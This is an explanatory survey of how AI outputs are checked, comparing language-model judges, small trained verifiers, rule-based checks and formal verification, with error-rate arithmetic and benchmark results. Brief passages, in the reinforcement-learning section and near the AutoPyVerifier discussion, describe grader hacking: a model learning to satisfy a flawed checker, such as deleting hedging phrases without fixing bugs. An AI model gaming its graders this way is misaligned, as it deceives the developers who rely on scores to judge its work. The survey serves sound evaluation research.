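# Checking AI outputs: language-model judges, small models, rules and formal verification compared

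## What checking an AI output involves

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, such as answers, summaries, computer code and instructions to other software. Its wrong outputs usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer often can't tell them apart. Checking an output means passing it to a checker, a person or program that returns a verdict of accept, reject or undecided. Most checkers are programs, because people are slow and expensive and a busy system may produce thousands of outputs an hour.

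Some checks run while a user waits. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes an output filter that screens each response before the user sees it. If the system is an agent, a model that acts through other software, the filter may also check each action before the agent takes it. Nobody knows in advance what users will ask, so the filter has no correct answers to compare responses against.

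Developers also check outputs when they test a model or a product before release, by giving it a fixed set of tasks and grading the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes how teams that skip this step wait for complaints, reproduce each fault by hand and hope that the repair breaks nothing else. Testers write their own questions, so they can often prepare reference answers, and a check can take a minute without causing problems.

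Checkers can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a high score, called the reward, which a checker can supply. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is now withdrawing, describes the same checkers for testing and training. They include exact text comparison, short Python programs and a second language model, and each returns a number. Errors matter differently in training because the model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly rewards, which OpenAI calls grader hacking. A model that does this scores well with the automatic grader and badly with human experts.

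### Four families of checker

An invented example shows how the families of checking methods differ. A shop's written policy lets customers return a laptop within 30 days of delivery. A customer whose laptop arrived 45 days ago asks the shop's AI assistant whether it is too late to return it. In a clear and polite reply, the assistant wrongly tells the customer that there is no problem because the return period is 45 days.

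A judge model is a general language model prompted to grade an output. The research literature calls this practice LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. The shop would give the judge the customer's question, the reply and some grading instructions, perhaps with a rubric listing what a reply must do to earn each score. If the prompt also contains the return policy, the judge can compare the reply's 45 days with the policy's 30 and explain the mismatch in a sentence. Without the policy, it can assess only whether the return period is plausible, and 45 days is. The judge may miss the error even with the policy in the prompt. IMDA warns that judge models can give inconsistent responses from one run to the next and can favour longer outputs. The advantage of a judge model is that it can also assess tone, clarity and completeness, which are hard to express in code. Before relying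 on it, the shop needs a set of replies that people have already graded, to check whether the judge agrees with their grades.

A small checking model is trained for one task, such as deciding whether a document supports a claim. Here it would receive the policy passage and the claim "the return period is 45 days" and return a number, say 0.04, which the shop compares with a threshold. Training it takes a large collection of documents and claims labelled with the correct verdicts. Developers often transfer a large model's checking ability to a smaller one, and *CompassVerifier* (2025) gives cost-effectiveness as the motive. The model also depends on receiving the right passage. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a check with a similar purpose, and its documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists a reference source and the user's query as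 required inputs. If the shop's search system fetches last year's policy, which allowed 45 days, the model will correctly find that the document supports the claim, but the customer will still get the wrong answer.

A rule-based check is ordinary code that applies fixed conditions. The shop's programmer could write one that finds any number followed by "days" in a reply, compares it with the number in the policy table and rejects the reply if the two differ. Someone has to write the rule and keep the table current, but each check then costs almost nothing. This rule would stop the reply in the example. However, it would pass "you have about six and a half weeks", which contains no number of days, and it would reject the correct reply "after 45 days it is too late", because 45 is not 30. A more reliable rule ignores the wording and refuses to open a return more than 30 days after the delivery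 date in the order record, although the customer may still read a false reply.

Whether rules can check an output depends on the condition. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) contrasts the requirement that a firm keep its logs for twenty-four months, which a few lines of code can check, with the requirement that a disclosure be adequate, which no amount of code can. The distinction has little to do with difficulty, since code can do the tedious work of checking dates across ten thousand records, while an inadequate disclosure may be obvious to anyone who reads it. Code can also check the shop's 30-day limit, but whether the assistant explained a refusal considerately is a matter of judgment.

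Formal verification means proving by machine that an output satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the statement covers. The exact statement of what is to hold is the specification. For the shop it might begin with one formula over two variables:

allowed → days ≤ 30

In words: if the shop allows a return, at most 30 days have passed since delivery. A language model then translates the conversation into the same variables, giving days = 45 and allowed = true. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, finds that these cannot. If "allowed" is true, the formula requires "days" to be at most 30, and 45 is more than 30. The reply contradicts the policy, and the shop can see which rule it breaks. (In mathematics the corresponding tool is a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows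 from the rules of its logic.)

For a single number, this method is an indirect way to make a comparison that code makes directly. It is more useful when conditions interact, such as a longer period for purchases made in December, a shorter one for opened boxes and an exception for faulty goods. The solver covers every combination that the formulas describe, including those a programmer might not think to test. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the documentation of a commercial service built on this approach, recommends it for rule sets such as mortgage approvals and insurance eligibility. The customer uploads a policy document, the service extracts variables and rules from it, and the customer then has to review and test the result.

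A proof establishes that an output meets the specification, but someone still has to establish that the specification is what the shop meant. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may come out as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. Similarly, a reply that accepts a laptop with a cracked screen on day 20 would pass if nobody had defined a variable for damage. The result would also be unreliable if the words were wrongly translated into variables, or if someone typed 60 instead of 30 in the specification. Yin (2026) observes in *Grading the Graders* that classical program verification trusts a human-written specification. With language models, both the output being checked and the specification may come from a model. Rules need the same scrutiny, since the 30 in the policy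 table is also a specification.

### False acceptances, false alarms and the base rate

A false acceptance is a wrong output that the checker passes, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass. A false alarm is a correct output that the checker does not pass, and its rate is the share of correct outputs that do not pass. Many publications use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but the meanings of these terms swap depending on whether the positive result is finding a fault or confirming a correct answer. IMDA, for instance, uses "false negative" for an unacceptable response that the evaluator fails to identify, which is a false acceptance.

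How useful a checker's flags are depends on the two rates and on the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before any check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a base rate of 5%, and the checker has a false-acceptance rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. It accepts 5 of the 50 wrong outputs and flags the other 45. It also flags 76 of the 950 correct ones.

| | Checker passes | Checker flags | Total |
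|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 874 | 76 | 950 |
| Total | 879 | 121 | 1,000 |

Of the 121 flags only 45 are right, or 37%. Someone who has just heard "10% and 8%" would probably guess a much higher figure. The flags are mostly wrong because there are nineteen correct outputs for every wrong one, and a small share of a large group can outnumber a large share of a small group. With *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false-acceptance rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

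share of flags that are right = *b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The share of a checker's flags that are right also depends on the base rate of errors. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same checker flags 450 of them and 40 correct ones, so 92% of its flags are right. If 50 in 10,000 are wrong, it flags 45 of them and 796 correct ones, so about 5% of its flags are right. A developer who measures the quality of flags on a test set in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore learn very little about their quality in a live service where errors are rare.

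The check in the table is still useful because it lowers the share of wrong outputs from 5% before checking to about 0.6% among those that pass (5 of 879). However, someone has to review the 121 flagged outputs to find the other 45 errors, which takes about four hours at two minutes each.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show most of this. The checker in the table gives the right verdict on 919 of the 1,000 outputs, or 92%. A program that accepted every output would score 95% without catching any bad ones.

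When a checker returns a score, the operator sets the threshold that balances false acceptances against false alarms. In a blog post about its grounding check, AWS explains that a higher threshold blocks more responses, and suggests a high one for customer-facing financial applications, which have little tolerance for inaccurate content. Raising the threshold can only reduce false acceptances and can only add false alarms, so reducing both requires a better checker.

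Some checkers may also decline to answer. Anthropic advises giving a judge model the option of returning "Unknown" when it lacks information, and AWS's logic-based service can report that a translation is ambiguous or a problem too complex. Coverage is the share of outputs on which a checker gives a definite verdict. Researchers call the general setting selective prediction. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that they judge a rule in this setting by its error rate on the cases it answers. That error rate should be read together with the coverage. A checker that decides 600 of 1,000 outputs and gets 6 of them wrong has an error rate of 1%, but it leaves 400 outputs undecided. If 380 of those are correct, they count as false alarms because they have not passed. With 950 correct outputs in all, the false-alarm rate is then at least 40%.

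An operator cannot see any of these error rates in a running system. The shop sees 879 accepted replies, and nothing marks the 5 bad ones. To estimate the rates, people have to grade a sample of outputs, including some that the checker accepted. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators validate any automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

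### Why a repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Suppose the programmer types 45 into the shop's policy table by mistake. The rule will then accept the assistant's wrong reply every time, so running it again will never reveal the fault. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this systematic error. JCGM, the committee behind the field's international vocabulary, defines it as the component of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, in replicate measurements. Unlike random error, which can be detected by repeating a measurement, systematic error can be detected only by checking against an independent reference, in this case the policy document.

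Judge models can be inconsistent, and they can also repeat the same error. Their verdicts may vary even when the operator sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science attributes some of this remaining variation to the way providers process requests in batches. Consistent verdicts may still be wrong, because the same blind spot can affect every run.

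A small checking model can be as repeatable as a rule, but its behavior is harder to predict and correct. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so on the same hardware and software it can return exactly the same score for the same input every time. However, nobody has written down the condition it applies, which is spread over millions of these parameters, adjusted during training to fit examples. Anyone can read the rule "reject if days exceed 30", predict that it will reject 31 days, and correct it by changing one number. If a model gives "45 days" a score of 0.04, its developers still have to run it on "six weeks" to find out what score that gets. If they dislike the result, they have to retrain the model, which may change its verdicts on other inputs.

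A check counts as a rule if a person can read its condition, whoever or whatever wrote it. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes many candidate checks in Python and a search procedure keeps a small set that best reproduces the labels on a collection of examples. The system learns from data, but it produces ordinary code, so its checks are rule-based. The paper presents this approach as a response to a trade-off: checkers built on language models can express almost any criterion but are error-prone and hard to control, while executable code is reliable and interpretable but often limited in what it can check.

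### Five yardsticks

The choice of checker depends on cost, latency, reproducibility and auditability as well as error rates. Cost is the money and labour needed to set a checker up, plus the charge for each verdict. Operators can lower the average charge per verdict with a cascade, in which more expensive checks run only on outputs that cheaper ones left undecided. Latency is the time from submitting an output to receiving the verdict. *When to use which check*, by the testing-software company Giskard, gives rough figures of under a millisecond for a rule and half a second to ten seconds for a judge model. Reproducibility is how consistently a checker gives the same verdict when it rechecks an output under the same conditions. Auditability is how well someone who was not there can later establish from the records what the checker examined, which criterion it applied and why it reached its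 verdict.

Stakes are the harm that follows when someone relies on a wrong output. IMDA rates severity higher where errors can affect health, safety or life opportunities, where the people affected are vulnerable, and where a fault could spread to connected systems. If the shop's assistant gets the return period wrong, the shop loses the price of a laptop or a customer's goodwill. A 10% false-acceptance rate might be tolerable there but would be unacceptable for an assistant that advises on whether a patient needs an ambulance.

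## Grading open-ended answers with a language model

A request for a travel blog post or for advice about a sore knee has too many acceptable answers for a programmer to list in advance, so developers usually grade responses to such requests with a judge model.

### From prompt to verdict

The operator writes a prompt containing everything the judge will see, normally the user's question, the answer, the grading criteria and the form the verdict should take. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used a typical prompt to grade research reports. They instructed the judge to answer "yes" if the report conveys the content of a criterion, even in different words, and "no" if the report covers it only partly. The judge has to begin its response with one of those two words and then briefly justify it.

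Language models write from left to right, so a justification that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it. To let reasoning inform the verdict, an operator can ask for the reasoning first or use a model that reasons before its visible response.

Ordinary code then reads the verdict, in this case from the first word. Some responses do not fit the requested form, so the operator has to decide how to handle them. Peng and colleagues gave them random verdicts, which is tolerable in an experiment, but a live service should treat them as undecided.

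The operator also chooses whether the judge grades answers singly or compares them. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score, say from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Six systems form 15 pairs, so 80 questions require 1,200 comparisons but only 480 single grades. A comparison can be used to rank two assistants, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to send to a customer.

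A rubric, a list of separate criteria, breaks the grade into smaller decisions. The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and code adds up the points. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write the usual score as

score = points of the criteria met / sum of all positive points

Suppose the shop with the 30-day return period awards 5 points for stating the limit, 3 for explaining what the customer can do instead and 2 for courtesy, and deducts 4 for promising something the policy doesn't allow. The assistant's wrong reply is polite but makes a false promise, so it scores (2 − 4) / 10 = −0.2. If the judge overlooks the promise, the score rises to 0.2. The shop can see which criteria the judge marked as met and recheck them one by one.

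### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Researchers were already experimenting with GPT-4 as a grader when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and studied it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Benchmarks at the time consisted largely of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and their scores barely distinguished the chatbots that users liked from the base models they were built on. Zheng and colleagues wanted to measure user preferences, and they collected two sets of human votes to test whether GPT-4 could replace human graders.

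MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes it collected in its first month.

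The table gives the agreement on the first MT-Bench questions, with GPT-4 comparing pairs of answers.

| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |

The paper's headline result, agreement of over 80%, comes from the first column. It covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, because it leaves out every case in which either side called a tie or GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer who compares two versions of the same assistant should therefore expect agreement closer to 70%.

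When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's explanation may have pointed some people to something they had overlooked. But people can also accept a wrong verdict because the explanation is fluent, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two causes.

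### Position, length and the judge's own text

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour an answer because of its position. They used GPT-3.5 to generate two similar answers to each question and had three judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The test was hard, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart, but the judges could declare a tie.

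The usual fix for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. An answer that won only because it came first will lose when it comes second, and the comparison counts as a tie. Asking twice doubles the number of judge calls, while choosing the order at random requires only one call per comparison. With a random order, position can still decide individual verdicts, but neither system benefits over many comparisons. Swapping doesn't correct a preference for long answers, because it doesn't change their length.

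The order of the answers seems to matter less for recent judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 1,850 pairs. JEV, a commercial model that returns only a label and its probability, changed its verdict on 95 of them, or about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge they tested. These pairs were not near-duplicates, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those of 2023.

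To test whether judges rate longer answers higher, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 chose the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 9% of the time. Elaborate writing can still mislead a judge. Li and colleagues found that JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 on pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborately written.

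The evidence that judges favour their own text was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to settle the question. A controlled test is difficult because it would require rewriting one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

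GPT-4 also made mistakes in grading elementary mathematics that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. In 20 trials on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, the number fell to 6, although GPT-4 still often copied the error it was supposed to find. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem without seeing the candidates' answers and then received its own solution as a reference. Models are much better at mathematics now, but an operator can still have the judge solve the problem before it sees the answer under review.

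### Rubrics for research and coding agents

Current judges often have to find evidence in much longer material. RuVerBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, contains 2,458 items, each with one output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets the criterion. Of these items, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The other 843 concern complete records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400 tokens.

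One example in the paper, condensed from a real case, shows how a judge can go wrong. A coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses, citing the rule by name. The criterion is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answers yes because the agent revealed no secrets. The agent was right to refuse, but it disclosed the instruction, so the judge's yes is a false acceptance. Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error among strong judges. Some treated partial evidence as full compliance, while others added requirements that the criterion did not contain.

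They scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, which equals 100% minus the average of the false-acceptance and false-alarm rates. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 94.7%, and the best judge of coding records, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. GPT-5.4's two error rates therefore average 10.6%. If both were 10.6%, it would flag about 130 of the 145 unmet coding criteria and 74 of the 698 met ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. The two rates probably differ, though. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step.

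People were not much better. Two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues then rechecked the disagreements to settle the final labels. Measured against those labels, the two groups scored 94.8% and 86.2% on coding records and 95.4% and 93.6% on research reports, so the best judge's score falls between theirs in both areas. The comparison favours the people, because any label the two groups agreed on became the final one, even if it was wrong.

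Peng and colleagues also tested how the operator's use of the judge affects the results, using six models and a fifth of the data. In one experiment, they added a sentence to the prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance. On coding records, this raised the scores of the two weakest models, Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5. A sentence that invited the judge to accept equivalent wording lowered their scores by more than 5 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. However, the strict wording lowered the score of the strongest model, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2 points. The sample is also small, with about 170 coding criteria, of which perhaps 29 were unmet. If the unmet criteria were spread evenly over the four categories that make up the score, a single changed verdict on one of them would move the score by nearly 2 points.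 It is safer to conclude that any change of prompt needs a new test against human labels.

Batching, or putting several criteria into one call, saves money because the judge reads the long record only once. For research reports, its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. For coding records, every model did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points, and Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two. An operator who has tested a judge on one criterion at a time can't assume that the result holds for a batch.

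Since the same judge can answer differently twice, some operators ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Let *p* be the probability that a single call gives the right verdict on a particular item. With three calls, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is right about 90% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 22%. On coding records, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points, but nine votes lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and repeated voting reinforced those errors. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

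### Medical answers

Criteria are harder to apply when they call for professional judgment. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades chatbots' replies to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three models from their makers' cheaper ranges judge a sample of these replies against the criteria, then compared the verdicts with the majority view of human raters. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the majority in 79.6% of cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 70.4%. Judges with this level of agreement could be acceptable for comparing two versions of a chatbot over thousands of replies, where many of the errors affect both versions alike, but their verdicts are a weak basis for releasing a single piece of medical advice.

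### What a verdict costs, and why people use judges

Li and colleagues measured the time and cost of the same 120 judgments with each of their judges. GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments and took a median of 1.9 seconds, with one judgment in twenty taking longer than 3.9 seconds. GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.39 and took 0.55 seconds. They ran GPT-6 at low reasoning effort and asked for no written explanation, so a judge that reasons longer and writes explanations would cost more. The three cheaper judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment wrote explanations and cost roughly $0.40 to $4 per 1,000 verdicts, calculated from their total bills.

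Human grading is far more expensive. Labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours of skilled work, which Peng and colleagues value at $49 an hour, or $24,500. That is about 12 minutes and $10 per item, including getting a second opinion and settling disagreements. The difference from GPT-6's 1.2 cents would be smaller if GPT-6 had to read equally long records, but probably still large.

The main argument for judge models is that many important qualities have no written rule. Zheng and colleagues considered it extremely difficult to write a program that assesses answers to open-ended questions. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when a good answer may share hardly any. A judge can apply a criterion like "explains the risk without alarming the patient" once someone has written it down.

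A judge also can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch examined six datasets in which several people had rated the same texts or conversations on a scale. A rater chose the same level as the rounded average of the others in only 51% to 73% of cases. So when a judge disagrees with one person's grade, another person might have disagreed with it too.

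### What agreement with people does not show

People who vote for the better of two answers may not check the facts, so a judge can agree with them and still miss errors. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, prompted to write its own answer first, chose correctly in 56.6% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o is newer than the GPT-4 model that had agreed with people 85% of the time.

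Judges have improved since then, but a judge that can recognise a good answer still may not be able to work out a correct one. Li and colleagues found that JEV scored within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read off the text, for example when the prompt contained the evidence. JEV trailed by 7 to 28 points when the judge had to derive the verdict, in mathematics, code, logic and specialist knowledge. On long prose passages without a reference, every language-model judge they tested performed close to chance while reporting high confidence.

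A judge can also agree with human labels for reasons other than a careful reading of the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their judges with two baselines that ignore the text. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, a program that gives constant ratings matched the human label 60% of the time, more often than any of the three judges. On LFQA, a set of long answers to everyday questions, a program told only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human label 68% of the time, and no judge was significantly better. A figure like 70% agreement therefore means little without knowing what a trivial rule would achieve on the same data.

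Judges can also mark lower than people, as the three judges did on essays by learners of English and on most of the other scales. On the essays, they chose the same level as the human label in 14% to 30% of cases, compared with 51% for individual raters. A constant difference may not change the ranking of essays, but it would fail many students if a school applied its usual pass mark. A sample of human grades would reveal the difference, and the school could then correct it. A second judge might not reveal it, because judges often share the same errors.

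### Checks that a model writes once as code

Each verdict from a language-model judge costs money, and nobody can read the rule behind it. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) proposed having the model write its grading logic as a program, which the operator can read and run on any number of answers. They asked GPT-4o for 52 short Python programs covering six criteria, including structure, relevance and readability. One program might count headings and linking words, and another might measure how many terms an answer shares with the question. A statistical procedure estimates how reliable each program is and uses those estimates to combine their votes. Some of the programs for factuality and safety call small trained models, so the collection is not purely rule-based.

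The programs cost $0.053 to write. Huang and colleagues estimate that judging each of their three datasets directly with GPT-4o would have cost between $133 and $300. To compare quality, they trained one small model on the programs' verdicts and another on a judge's verdicts. The model trained on the programs' verdicts usually scored lower. It scored 73% against the other model's 83% on held-out data from one dataset, and 63% against 74% on held-out data from another. On reasoning questions from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, it scored 21 to 28 points lower.

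The paper emphasises a category of difficult chat questions, on which the programs scored higher in two of the three datasets. In one, they scored 40.6% against 38.4%, but each question offers two answers, so both models did worse than random guessing. The gain in the other, 57.4% against 48.7%, is more meaningful.

The programs resisted some biases better than the small judge models in the test did. When the researchers added unsupported references to an answer, the programs chose the altered version in 3% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B chose it in 81%. Swapping the order of the answers left the programs' verdict unchanged in 86% of cases, against 53% for Qwen. Ties probably explain at least some of the programs' changed verdicts, because each program scores the two answers separately and votes for the second if the scores are equal.

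Dhole and colleagues tried a similar method on written rubrics. They had three models turn each criterion into a Python function and tested whether the functions picked the better of two answers. The fastest version took 0.009 seconds per answer, 192 times faster than a judge model that read the same rubric. The best programs were right 91% of the time on arguments and 75% on general assistant replies, close to GPT-5.5's 90% and 79% when it judged directly. These scores are the best of nine versions, and others did much worse, so an operator would need labelled examples to pick a good one.

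On HealthBench, the best version of the word-matching program picked the preferred answer in only 53% of pairs, against 64% for GPT-5.5. Both figures are low, but some of the apparent errors may be defensible choices, because the preferred answer was always the one a physician had written. Still, a program that looks for words can hardly detect whether a reply recommends urgent care at the right moment.

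The method works better when many texts have to answer the same question. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each of several hundred search topics to grade documents for relevance. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for the organisation's name and for a sentence that mentions its founding together with 1865 or 1878. The model put those years into the program, and a wrong year would have distorted every document's grade.

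Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and running them required no further model calls. They became cheaper than using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge at about 200 to 350 documents per topic. They agreed with professional assessors about as well as Sonnet did on three collections of short passages, but were clearly worse on two collections of longer documents. Their main error was missing relevant passages. For example, a passage that explained cold bridging, heat loss through gaps in insulation, got the lowest grade because it never used the phrase. On two of the passage collections, the programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages assessors had rated highest. That share fell below 9% when the model saw 16 graded examples per topic before writing the programs.

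A single program for all topics performed far worse. This limits the method's use in a live chat service, where most questions are new and few receive hundreds of answers. Only criteria that apply to every reply are worth turning into code there.

*AutoPyVerifier* also repairs its Python checks as it searches. After each round, a language model examines examples that the current checks wrongly accepted or rejected and proposes changes. The search raised the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error into one number out of 100, by up to 55 points over the model's first draft. The final sets of checks contain only one to six functions. GPT-4.1 followed instructions better when it could run the checks on its own drafts, and its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 34.7% to 51.7%.

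The 55-point gain is measured against a poor first draft, not a judge model, and on the same labelled outputs that guided the search. The checks in that case tested whether an agent had called the right functions, and their score rose from 30.1 to 85.1 on outputs from GPT-4.1. On outputs from another model, the first draft and the final version both scored 49.7. Other sets of checks transferred well, including one that gained 54 points on the second model's outputs. The checks also still depend partly on a language model, which extracts the fields that the code examines, such as the final answer, and can make mistakes.

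Some of the checks the search finds are superficial. The final set for programming problems includes a function that flags phrases such as "maybe" and "let's try" in the submitted code. These phrases may often accompany bugs, but a model trained against this check could learn to delete them without fixing the bugs.

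## Marking mathematical answers with rules and trained verifiers

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, which a tester can write down in advance. The checker then only has to decide whether the model's final answer matches it, which is much easier than grading an essay. Because the checker ignores the reasoning, a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out will still pass. Finding those mistakes would require checking the whole solution.

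The same mathematical answer can be written in many forms, which complicates matching. A rule-based matcher handles the forms its programmers thought of, while a trained verifier, a small model that compares answers, can also recognise others.

### How a rule-based matcher works

*Math-Verify* is a widely used matcher from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. It first searches the response for the final answer, trying specific patterns before general ones and starting with the last match if a pattern occurs several times. It then cleans up this answer, for example by removing units, and parses it into a mathematical object that an algebra program can handle. Finally, it compares this object with the parsed reference answer.

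If the reference is 1/2 and the response is 0.5, a text comparison fails, but the matcher accepts the answer because the two numbers are equal. For formulas, it subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. For sets, it compares the elements and ignores their order, so {3, 1, 2} matches {1, 2, 3}.

The answer (1, 2) is harder to mark because it may mean the point with coordinates 1 and 2 or the interval of all numbers between 1 and 2. The question would settle this, but the comparison step receives only the two answers. The ambiguity is harmless if both are written the same way, but a model may write the interval as 1 < x < 2. Math-Verify accepts (1, 2) when the reference is 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects 1 < x < 2 when the reference is (1, 2). This is deliberate, because a model asked to solve 2 < 2x < 4 could otherwise copy out the question and get full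 marks. However, a model that solves the problem and writes 1 < x < 2 also fails.

Verdicts can also change between versions of the program. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the program's change log, version 0.4.0 added support for comparing inequalities with intervals.

### Correct answers that rules reject

Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models included 1,324 difficult mathematics problems, and models had to end each response with a fixed sentence containing the answer. If a model ended differently, the old matcher often found no answer. It also rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with a new matcher. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled,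 because these models usually put the answer in a box that the old matcher couldn't read.

Higher scores do not prove better marking, since a matcher that accepted every answer would raise them further. Hugging Face gives convincing examples of repaired errors but does not report how many wrong answers the new matcher accepts. Whether 0.333333 should pass for 1/3 also depends on whether the question asked for an exact value.

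Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the false-alarm rates of three matchers on responses from one open reasoning model.

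| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Verl, a rule-based matcher that mostly compares text, rejected 14% of correct answers, which the paper gives as its headline figure for rules in general. The two matchers that parse formulas rejected about half as many. In one typical error, a matcher did not accept 45° as equal to π/4. The matchers rarely accepted wrong answers, and at least 99% of the answers each one accepted were right. On general science questions, where answers vary more, they rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

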